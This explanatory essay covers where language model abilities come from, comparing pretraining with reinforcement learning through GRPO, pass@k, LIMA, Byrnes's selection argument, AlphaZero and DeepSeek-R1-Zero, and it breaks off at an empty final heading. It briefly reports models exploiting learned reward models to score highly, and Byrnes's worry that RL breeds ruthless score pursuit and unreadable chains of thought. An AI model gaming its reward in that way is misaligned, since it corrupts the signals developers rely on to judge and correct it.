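# Reinforcement learning and pretraining: where the abilities of language models come from

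## How a language model is trained, and what crediting a stage means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token throughout a very large body of text. Developers then train it to imitate chosen examples, and after that they apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely.

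For some years, RL was a modest last step in training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, dates the change to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and large-scale RL became central to training. Researchers have argued ever since about what RL contributes. It may only make a model reliably show abilities it already has from pretraining, or it may create some new ones. In either case, the gain may not justify the resources it takes. They disagree partly because "How much comes from RL?" can be read in at least four ways, which can give very different answers for the same model.

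### The stages, with one problem

We can show what each stage does with a simple exercise, adding up all the prime numbers below 20, which gives 77. Lambert uses this sum to explain automatic checking in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from his course on post-training, and it works for the earlier stages too.

During pretraining, the model predicts each next token of its training text, which includes number tables, textbooks and exercise sheets among everything else. Nobody gives it problems to solve. After the words "the primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17", a well-trained model puts most of its probability on 19. The model that pretraining produces is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. If the text is an exercise asking for the sum of the primes below 20, the model may write the answer, 77, but it may also write a second exercise, because on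 exercise sheets one question follows another. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, on 5.5 trillion tokens.

Mid-training keeps the prediction task but changes the text to include a larger share of worked mathematics and code, so the primes exercise now tends to come with a solution. Ettinger and colleagues used a mix of 100 billion tokens, in which they deliberately included instructions and samples of step-by-step reasoning. The average mathematics score of their 7-billion-weight version rose from 23.5 to 59.8, although the mix was less than 2% of the size of the text they had used up to that point, measured in tokens.

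All training after this is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on questions with complete answers. For a reasoning model, each example answer begins with a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. If the question is to add the primes from 2 to 19, the chain of thought checks each number in turn (2 is prime, 4 is not because it is 2 × 2) and ends with the last sum, 58 + 19 = 77. The SFT set for the larger Olmo 3 model has about 2.25 million examples.

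In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and RL then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Two answers to the primes exercise may both reach 77, but people will probably prefer one that lists the primes over one that makes them hard to find. The method suits requests with no single right answer, such as Lambert's example of explaining opportunity cost. At this stage, Olmo 3 uses a related method that takes less compute, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate preference model.

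The last stage is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with the correct answer, 77, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For a coding task, the program runs tests. In the basic version, it does not separately score the reasoning before the answer.

Actual training recipes depart from this order. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes DeepSeek-R1's training as alternating between SFT and RL. According to Lambert, by 2026 some developers were training a specialist model for each domain and then merging them into one.

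### The two objectives

Pretraining, mid-training and SFT all minimise the next-token loss. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. If the model gives 19 a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the sum (with natural logarithms); at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Every token is a target.

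RL maximises the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R(q, y)]

θ is the model's weights, q is a problem, y is a rollout (one complete attempt by the model), and R is the reward. E is the average over problems and the model's own rollouts. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, J is the model's accuracy when it answers each problem once.

There is no target text in this formula, and the check has no slope to follow, since 77 is right and 76 is as wrong as any other number. RL algorithms get round this with an identity, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write for the right-or-wrong case in roughly this form:

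∇p = E[(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | q)]

On the left, p is the model's chance of solving the problem, and ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. On the right, π(y | q) is the probability that the model writes rollout y, and b is a baseline that does not depend on the rollout. So the algorithm samples some rollouts and makes those that scored above the baseline more probable and the others less probable, which raises accuracy on average.

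The two objectives are more similar than they look. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts SFT and RL into one formula, in which each token's gradient is multiplied by a coefficient. This coefficient is always 1 for SFT, but for RL it depends on the reward and can be negative. The other difference is where the training text comes from, which matters in practice. When the DeepSeekMath team fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, sampling those answers from the current model worked about as well at first as sampling them from the starting model, and clearly better later in training.

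*RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual set-up, which spreads one reward evenly over all tokens of a rollout, amounts to supervised learning driven by outcomes. Its experiments offer limited support. On school word problems and a number puzzle, repeated rounds of SFT on both good and bad samples performed comparably to a standard RL algorithm. If the equivalence holds more widely, much of the dispute about "RL" is about the effects of training a model on its own graded attempts, whatever the algorithm is called.

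### One step of GRPO

Algorithms differ in how they choose the baseline. PPO, an older method, estimates it by training a second network similar in size to the language model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced, needs no second network because it samples several rollouts for the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for the primes exercise and two of them end in 77. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, about 0.433. GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

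- each correct rollout: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong rollout: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage, which is a crude way to assign credit. If a wrong rollout listed all eight primes correctly and slipped only in the final addition, the update makes all its tokens less likely, including the correct steps. If a rollout reached 77 by luck, the update makes all its tokens more likely. These errors should tend to cancel over many problems. If only one of the eight rollouts had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success affects the update more than a common one.

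To limit each update, the algorithm caps the benefit from moving any token's probability too far at once. The original version also subtracts a penalty as the model drifts from a reference copy. Lambert reports that developers usually dropped this penalty for mathematics problems with a single answer and are bringing it back for long tasks that use tools.

If all eight rollouts are wrong, the mean reward is 0, every reward minus the mean is 0, and the problem produces no update. Eight correct rollouts also produce no update. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. They applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. Developers filter problems for this reason, and Lambert lists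 several who keep only those that the model solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time.

Hard problems lose the most training signal, because often every attempt in a group fails. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success. With 64 attempts per problem, the number in *DeepSeekMath*, the figure is still 53%. A problem the model has no chance of solving never produces a signal of its own. Training on other problems would first have to raise that chance above zero, and much of the disagreement about RL is about how often that happens.

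### Counting successes over many attempts

Rare successes need a measure that can register them, and ordinary accuracy barely does. The usual choice is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled attempts; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a single problem with success probability p, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the formula

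pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the model gets 256 attempts at the one-in-a-hundred problem, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 7.6%, so the model solves it at least once about 92% of the time. A problem that would usually give GRPO no learning signal with eight rollouts therefore looks almost solved at k = 256.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these curves over all its problems, and it can distinguish models that have the same pass@1. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. At k = 8, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.6%. This is why researchers compare base models with their RL-trained versions at large k, although they dispute what the comparison measures.

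Evaluators do not know p and have to estimate it from a sample. Putting the observed success rate into the formula looks natural and goes wrong. With two successes in eight attempts it gives a pass@4 of 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, shows that this shortcut comes out consistently too low. The estimator proposed there takes n attempts, of which c succeed, and computes

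pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible picks that contain no success. For n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4 it is 15/70, which makes pass@4 79%. The estimator is unbiased because any given pick of k independent attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the share of failed picks has exactly that value on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out the conditions: the attempts must be independent draws from the model, and n should be fairly large relative to k. With n equal to k, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1.

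### Four readings of "how much comes from RL"

The simplest reading is the share of compute. Ettinger and colleagues give about 47 days for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model and about 9 days for all of its first post-training, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. After the release they continued the RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. By arithmetic from their figures, this extension took about 11% as much GPU time as the base model had. Even so plain a number needs a convention, because an RL run spends most of its effort writing rollouts: for Olmo 3, Lambert gives 5 to 14 times as much compute for generating text as for updating weights. (At the largest developers RL may take a far bigger share, on an outside estimate that Lambert relays.)

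We can also ask how much of the information in the weights came from RL. Training logs don't record this, but we can put an upper limit on it. Eight rollouts on the primes exercise may run to thousands of tokens, but the checker only marks each rollout right or wrong, which gives at most eight bits of information about the task. In pretraining, by contrast, every token is a target. Still, a small amount of information can change a model's answers a lot. For example, a habit of rechecking the addition before answering might take up very little room in the weights and correct a great many answers.

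Most published claims about a training stage concern how much accuracy rises when developers add it. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) define the effect of a stage as the final model's performance minus the performance it would have had without that stage's updates. Measuring this properly requires retraining the model without the stage. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate it from records of the original run. In three-stage tests on small image and text classifiers, their estimates correlated with the results of real retraining at between 0.55 and 0.98. Their error bound grows exponentially with the number of training steps that follow a stage, so pretraining, which comes first, is the hardest stage to credit this way. They leave open whether the method works for large models.

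Developers normally settle for scores after each stage. These are Ettinger and colleagues' for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

Between the DPO column and the last one, RL added 7 points in mathematics and 34 in following instructions, while factual recall fell by 6. The 34 points are about half the final score on IFBench, although RL used only a small share of the GPU time. Some of what is credited to SFT in the table also comes from RL done elsewhere, because the SFT examples contain reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which had already been through RL. The size of the RL gain also depended on the preceding stage, as Ettinger and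 colleagues found that RL improved the model more after DPO than straight after SFT.

Finally, crediting a stage can mean saying what it could do without the others. DeepSeek ran something close to this test with R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes as trained directly from the DeepSeek-V3 base model using GRPO, with rewards for accuracy and format and no SFT. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The full R1, which included rounds of SFT, scored 79.8% in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so RL alone brought the base model most of the way to R1's score. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. The same paper lists DeepSeek-V3, after its own post-training, at 39.2%. R1 gained 41 points over that model, while R1-Zero gained 55 over the base model.

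R1-Zero skipped SFT but still needed pretraining, because RL on random weights would fail. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and roughly even probabilities, the chance of writing "77" as a single token and then stopping is about one in ten billion, so practically every group of rollouts would give no learning signal.

The shares credited to each stage need not add up to 100%. Without RL, R1-Zero's score falls from 71.0 to 15.6, so RL accounts for 55.4 points, or 78% of the score. Without pretraining, the score falls to about zero, so pretraining accounts for 100%. Both figures are correct, but they sum to 178% because most of the points need both stages, and each subtraction counts those points in full. Averaging over the two possible orders of adding the stages, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value, would make the shares sum to 100%. It gives pretraining 43.3 points and RL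 27.7, but half of the calculation relies on a model that goes through RL before it has learned any language, and nobody would build such a model.

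## The view that pretraining holds the abilities and RL selects among them

On this view, a language model acquires nearly all its abilities while it learns to predict text, and RL makes it use the right ones more often. At a 2016 machine learning conference, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, compared learning to a cake in which predictive learning is the cake, supervised learning is the icing, and RL is the cherry. Lambert applies the comparison to language models, with pretraining as the bulk of the cake, SFT as the icing, and RLHF and RLVR as the cherry. He adds that RL may now use too much compute to count as just the cherry for models that carry out long tasks with tools.

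### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a testable version of this idea in *LIMA*. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment (meaning post-training in general) teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach the format. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts with answers, mostly from forums and how-to sites, and used no RL. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

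Many of those prompts asked for text such as advice or a travel plan, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested tasks with checkable answers in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the other copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers to those same problems 84% of the time, which casts doubt on preference as a measure of ability.

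Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors by type and found that formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 fine-tuning examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. One of their results still favours pretraining, because the better base models stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning data.

Part of this quarrel is about words, since "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one. They ask how long a program must be to get a given score out of a given model:

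C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights, and P_θ a program that can use those weights. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches δ, but the length of any program that does is an upper limit. The three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to raise the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3's score to 72.2%.

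Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared training stages. With random weights, the best program they found got the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 600 kilobytes. After post-training, increasing the program's size beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. This largely fits the selection view, since pretraining made a good score possible and post-training let a much smaller program reach one. The fit isn't perfect, because post-training also raised the best score of SmolLM3, a smaller model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Both models' post-training data also included GSM8K's training problems, so some of the effect may be practice on the same kind of question.

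Another difficulty is that the measure counts a program's length but ignores its running time. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the code for such self-play is short compared with the skill it produces. A short program can therefore build an ability while it runs, rather than find it in the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues confine the hypothesis to tasks that would need a long program if no model were available, but they concede that this length is hard to estimate. The difficulty matters little for a prompt, which doesn't change the weights, but it matters more for long training runs such as RL.

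### Elicitation, and the habits it depends on

Lambert rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis but keeps the idea behind it. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post on his blog Interconnects, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours that the base model already has. He compares it to Formula 1, where most teams begin the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season on aerodynamics and other systems, and can make the car dramatically faster. He thinks "superficial" is the wrong word because a base model trained by RL on some mathematics problems learns to write out a full chain of thought and then scores higher on a range of reasoning tests.

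In his lecture on reasoning models, Lambert adds that this kind of RL seems to have become workable only with base models from about 2024 onwards. He also cites a finding from Xiaomi's MiMo model that the share of mathematics and code in pretraining limits what RL can achieve. Both points suggest that RL depends on what the base model learned in pretraining, but Lambert lists whether RL discovers new capabilities or elicits existing ones as an open question.

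Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tried to identify that something. They gave two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical RL training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game initially, but after 250 steps of RL, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

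The difference, they suspected, lay in four habits that the models either had or lacked before RL began:

- verification, or checking a result against the target
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that is failing
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen's base model showed all four behaviors far more often than Llama's. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed them more often than the small one but still seldom backtracked. This fits how RL works, since an update can only reinforce what appears in successful rollouts.

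To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned the small Llama on Countdown solutions that another model had written and that displayed the habits, then repeated the RL. After RL, the model matched or beat Qwen. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Chains of thought of the same length but filled with placeholder tokens did not help, so extra length does not explain the improvement. RL also selected among the habits. In models that had learned all four, it strengthened verification and backtracking, while the other two faded.

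They also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text chosen for the habits and rewritten as questions with worked reasoning. Llama again matched Qwen after RL, while similar text without the habits gave little improvement. The evidence comes from one game and two small models, but the controls are good, and the results support the claim that RL builds on behaviour already present. They give less support to the idea that pretraining always supplies that behaviour, because Llama showed these habits too rarely to be useful after its ordinary pretraining, and a little imitation afterwards was enough to add them.

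### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a fuller case in July 2026. He groups pretraining and SFT together as imitation, a division that fits this result, and claims that imitation explains far more of what language models can do than RLVR does. He emphasizes that RL still matters, comparing it to an elephant in a room with Mount Everest. He also counts it as RL when one company trains on chains of thought from another company's RL-trained model, so the reasoning that Olmo 3 imitated from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 would count as RL.

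According to Byrnes, models acquire human knowledge and methods through imitation, including what people do when a problem is hard, such as pressing on, going back, questioning an assumption or trying another approach. Models don't learn well from text when to make each of these moves, but they can learn it from practice with a reward, which greatly improves long chains of thought. Byrnes relies on interpretability work by Venhoff and colleagues (2025), which found that RL mainly teaches a model to coordinate mechanisms already present in the base model. He also cites studies in which base models allowed many attempts do about as well as RL-trained ones, and notes that RL's reward signal carries little information. He warns against relying heavily on any of these experiments, because they used open models that are now old.

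Byrnes also cites the fact that people can still read chains of thought. RLVR normally rewards only the final answer, so he thinks nothing in it would keep the preceding text in good English. If RL had rebuilt a model's way of thinking, the text should have drifted towards strings of tokens that mean nothing to people. Actual chains of thought can be odd, but they are still much closer to ordinary prose than to such strings, so Byrnes infers that RL has moved models only a modest distance from the text they imitated.

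His example of RL building a body of knowledge is AlphaZero, whose training took it past what chess and Go players had worked out over centuries. He also imagines a teenager who takes her first number theory class and, many years later, understands some of the most advanced mathematics. Her younger self couldn't read her later notes, even the parts written in words rather than symbols. By contrast, he says, mathematicians who study recent proofs by language models can follow them using concepts they already have or can learn from textbooks written by people.

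He quantifies the comparison with invented figures. Suppose a model with random weights would complete some task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. Imitation then contributes 322 doublings of the probability and RL about 10, but RL contributes 89.9 of the 90 percentage points of accuracy. The doublings are a better guide to how the ability came to exist, while the percentage points are a better guide to what a user would notice if the developer had skipped RL.

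### What his critics said

Few of Byrnes's critics dispute that pretraining supplies most of the information. One argued that we can conclude little from this, because most of the information is trivia, such as which pastry a bakery is known for. General methods can be very compact (a working RL algorithm fits into about 500 lines of Python), and a small change to a model's general reasoning or goals could matter more than everything else it knows. Byrnes broadly agreed, except that he thought pretraining also shapes goals. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model can use tools, such a plan can become an action.

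Another critic objected to the inference from readable text. A mathematician with a new idea writes it down in familiar terms, and may leave out the new way of seeing the problem. A model's chain of thought could likewise be readable but omit much of the computation behind the answer. Byrnes replied that he could accept some new internal strategies, and claimed only that RLVR cannot have completely transformed a model whose chains of thought stay generally readable. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but its premise also has a gap, because developers sometimes reward readable text. The readability of DeepSeek-R1 and Magistral is partly a result of RL, since their developers, according to Lambert, penalised the models during RL for switching into Chinese or French while reasoning.

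One reader asked why companies would give RL 20% or more of their training compute if it is so inefficient, since they ought to shift compute between stages until the last unit used in each brings the same benefit. Byrnes answered that companies badly want the small change that RL makes. They can get it more cheaply by distillation, which trains a model to imitate one that already reasons well, but distillation can't take them past the best existing model. He also revised a heading that had said an hour of computing on RL should contribute far less to capabilities, so that it now refers to information instead.

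Another reply is that pretraining has diminishing returns. If the remaining reducible loss in pretraining falls as compute to the power −0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of it. A developer could then sensibly put the next dollar into RL even if pretraining had supplied nearly all of the model's ability. This reply holds even if RL's share is much larger than 20%, as it may be. Lambert relays an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL grow from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining shrinks from 67% to 7%. The estimate raises a different problem for Byrnes, because models trained with that much RL may no longer resemble the older ones he uses as evidence.

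Liu and colleagues (2025) claim that RL-trained models solve problems on which the base model fails at every attempt. Such reports are the hardest cases for Byrnes, who suspects that the length of the solutions explains them. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds about once in 10²⁰ tries, which in practice means never. If RL raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time, although every step was available from the start. This is a good explanation of how an ability can seem to come from nowhere. But a base model gives some probability to every possible next token, so if any chain of available steps counts as already present, no result could show that RL had created an ability. The selection view needs a limit on how improbable a solution can be before it counts as new, and Byrnes doesn't give one.

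Byrnes cares about the question partly because it bears on models' goals. He expects abilities learned by imitation to come with roughly human motives, and RL to favour the ruthless pursuit of a high score, so more RLVR would gradually dilute whatever decency a model learned from human text. One critic was not much reassured by pretraining's larger share, because nobody knows how much RL it takes to dilute that decency. Byrnes called this a reasonable position.

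## The view that RL creates new abilities

Trial and error can make a machine better than its teachers, at least in some settings. Byrnes accepts this for AlphaZero, so the disagreement is about how closely a language model trained by RL resembles a system that taught itself chess. Researchers who think RL creates abilities cite the game-playing systems, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and, more recently, new mathematics as evidence.

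### From human games to none

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, was first trained much as a language model is. DeepMind trained a network to predict the moves in a database of human games, then improved it with RL by having it play against earlier versions of itself. In DeepMind's tests, the RL version won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to predict human moves. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move, move 37, that commentators at first thought was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in ten thousand.

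AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, used no human games, so it could not have selected its moves from ones that imitation had made possible. A defender of the selection view could still explain AlphaGo's move that way, because a probability of one in ten thousand is more than zero. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and after three days won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could master three such different games, and notes that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb to program for Go.

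AlphaZero's network takes a board position and computes a probability p for each legal move, along with an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, a search program uses both outputs to look ahead. The share of the search that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because looking ahead exposes some bad moves. When the game ends, the rules give the true result, z. Training then reduces

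loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over the legal moves a (the full version adds a small term to keep the weights from growing). The network's estimates move towards real results, and its first guesses move towards what the search would choose. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves, and the cycle repeats.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game chess match between DeepMind's AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Much of its strength must therefore have come from the network's learned ability to pick out which positions were worth examining.

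Board games suit this method unusually well. Every game ends with a result under exact rules, so even random play produces something to learn from, but a language model with random weights would practically never earn a reward. Self-play also keeps supplying problems of the right difficulty, because the opponent improves along with the player. A Go player facing an equal copy of itself wins about half its games, and at that success rate only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts would be silent in Bay and Yearick's sense. A computer can also easily play millions of games. Mathematics with checkable answers shares some of these advantages, but its problems don't automatically get harder as the model improves.

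AlphaGo also showed a drawback of RL. The RL network was the stronger player, but the search program worked better when its candidate moves came from the imitation network. DeepMind's researchers guessed that this was because human players consider a wider variety of promising moves.

### Silver and Sutton's "era of experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience, meaning data that an agent produces by acting in an environment. They credit human data with making language models so general. But they think that progress from human data alone is slowing, and that human data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet.

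They expect agents to change in four ways:

- An agent will learn over months or years in one continuous stream, where a chatbot today usually deals with short, separate conversations.
- It will act on the world and observe it directly, as well as talking with people.
- Its rewards will come from measured consequences. A health agent, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep.
- It will plan and reason in ways that may differ from human thought.

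The change in rewards matters most for the dispute about RL. When people score an answer before anyone has tried it, their understanding limits what the agent can learn, because they may mark down a better idea that they don't recognise. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about reasoning. An agent trained to imitate the thinking of several thousand years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. To get past such limits, an agent would have to make predictions and check them against the world.

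The main example given for this view is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, and its RL algorithm generated about 100 million more.

Sutton had argued for something similar in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". As The Decoder summarises it, the largest advances in AI come from machines that improve themselves with massive compute and little built-in knowledge. Pretraining fits this lesson only partly, because it is a general method that uses enormous compute but learns from the written record of human knowledge.

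*Welcome to the Era of Experience* is mainly a forecast about agents that don't exist yet. A reader could accept all of it and still think that current language models owe nearly everything to human text. Applying the argument to current models requires an example of RL doing something comparable with a language model, and Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as one.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the closest language model equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, although it began from a pretrained base model. DeepSeek left out SFT because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried, and that RL without SFT would be more likely to produce new reasoning patterns.

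DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, without suggesting any method. A program then added two rewards with equal weight, one for a correct answer (or code that passed its tests) and one for using the tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this run because models tend to exploit their flaws during long RL training to get a high score. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts in 10,400 steps.

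*DeepSeek-R1*, as first posted in January 2025, reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The revised version, which uses the figures published in *Nature*, reports a final accuracy of 77.9%. In both versions, a majority vote over many answers raises the score to 86.7%. The revised version also describes a jump in accuracy at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length to 65,536 tokens, which may explain why it reports 77.9% rather than 71.0%.

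The gains were largest on hard problems. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from about 55% to 90%, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). Accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90 to 95% early in training and stayed there.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not part of the reward. The DeepSeek team counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model stopped working on an equation with nested square roots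 and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then went back over the problem from the beginning.

DeepSeek took this as evidence that the right incentive is enough for a model to develop advanced strategies without being taught how to solve the problem. If so, a model can discover methods through RL that other models can then learn with less compute by distillation, as DeepSeek's smaller models did from R1.

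### Had the base model had its "aha moment" already?

The objection is that the model already had the strategy before RL began. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues whose claim Byrnes answered.) The base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait", and sometimes went back to verify a problem's conditions. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "awkward silence" as a stage direction, said it was overthinking and started again. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

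DeepSeek concedes much of this in the supplement. The team trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the training data included a large amount of reasoning text. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and RL could identify and improve the good ones, which is close to what the selection view claims.

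The longer responses are also weaker evidence than they seem. The original GRPO divides a rollout's contribution to the update by the rollout's length. Suppose two wrong answers to the primes exercise both have an advantage of −0.58. Each token receives −0.00058 if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long. GRPO therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token, and wrong answers tend to grow longer. When Liu and colleagues removed this bias, wrong answers largely stopped growing longer, and accuracy held up. DeepSeek's word counts have a related weakness, because a longer response has room for more of every word. The surge in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit.

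These objections weaken the claim about reflection much more than the claim that RL raises accuracy. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 RL runs on base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". The word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs, yet the median gain in accuracy across all 18 was 42.9 points. So RL can raise scores a great deal without making a model write "wait", the best-known sign of an "aha moment". Not all of this gain is new reasoning, however. One base model rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but its score before RL was low partly because the prompt format didn't suit it.

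The remaining rise in accuracy is large and could come from either selection or creation. Supporters of creation can point to problems that ProRL's trained models solved but their base model failed at every attempt, or they can look for novelty in how RL combines skills that a model already has separately.

Scale might also change the result. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL without SFT on a model with a trillion weights and presents the outcome as support for the bitter lesson. It also reports that the simplest version of this training produced chains of thought that were far from readable and concise. Like the language penalties used for DeepSeek-R1, this finding weakens Byrnes's argument from readable text.

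### The developers' bet

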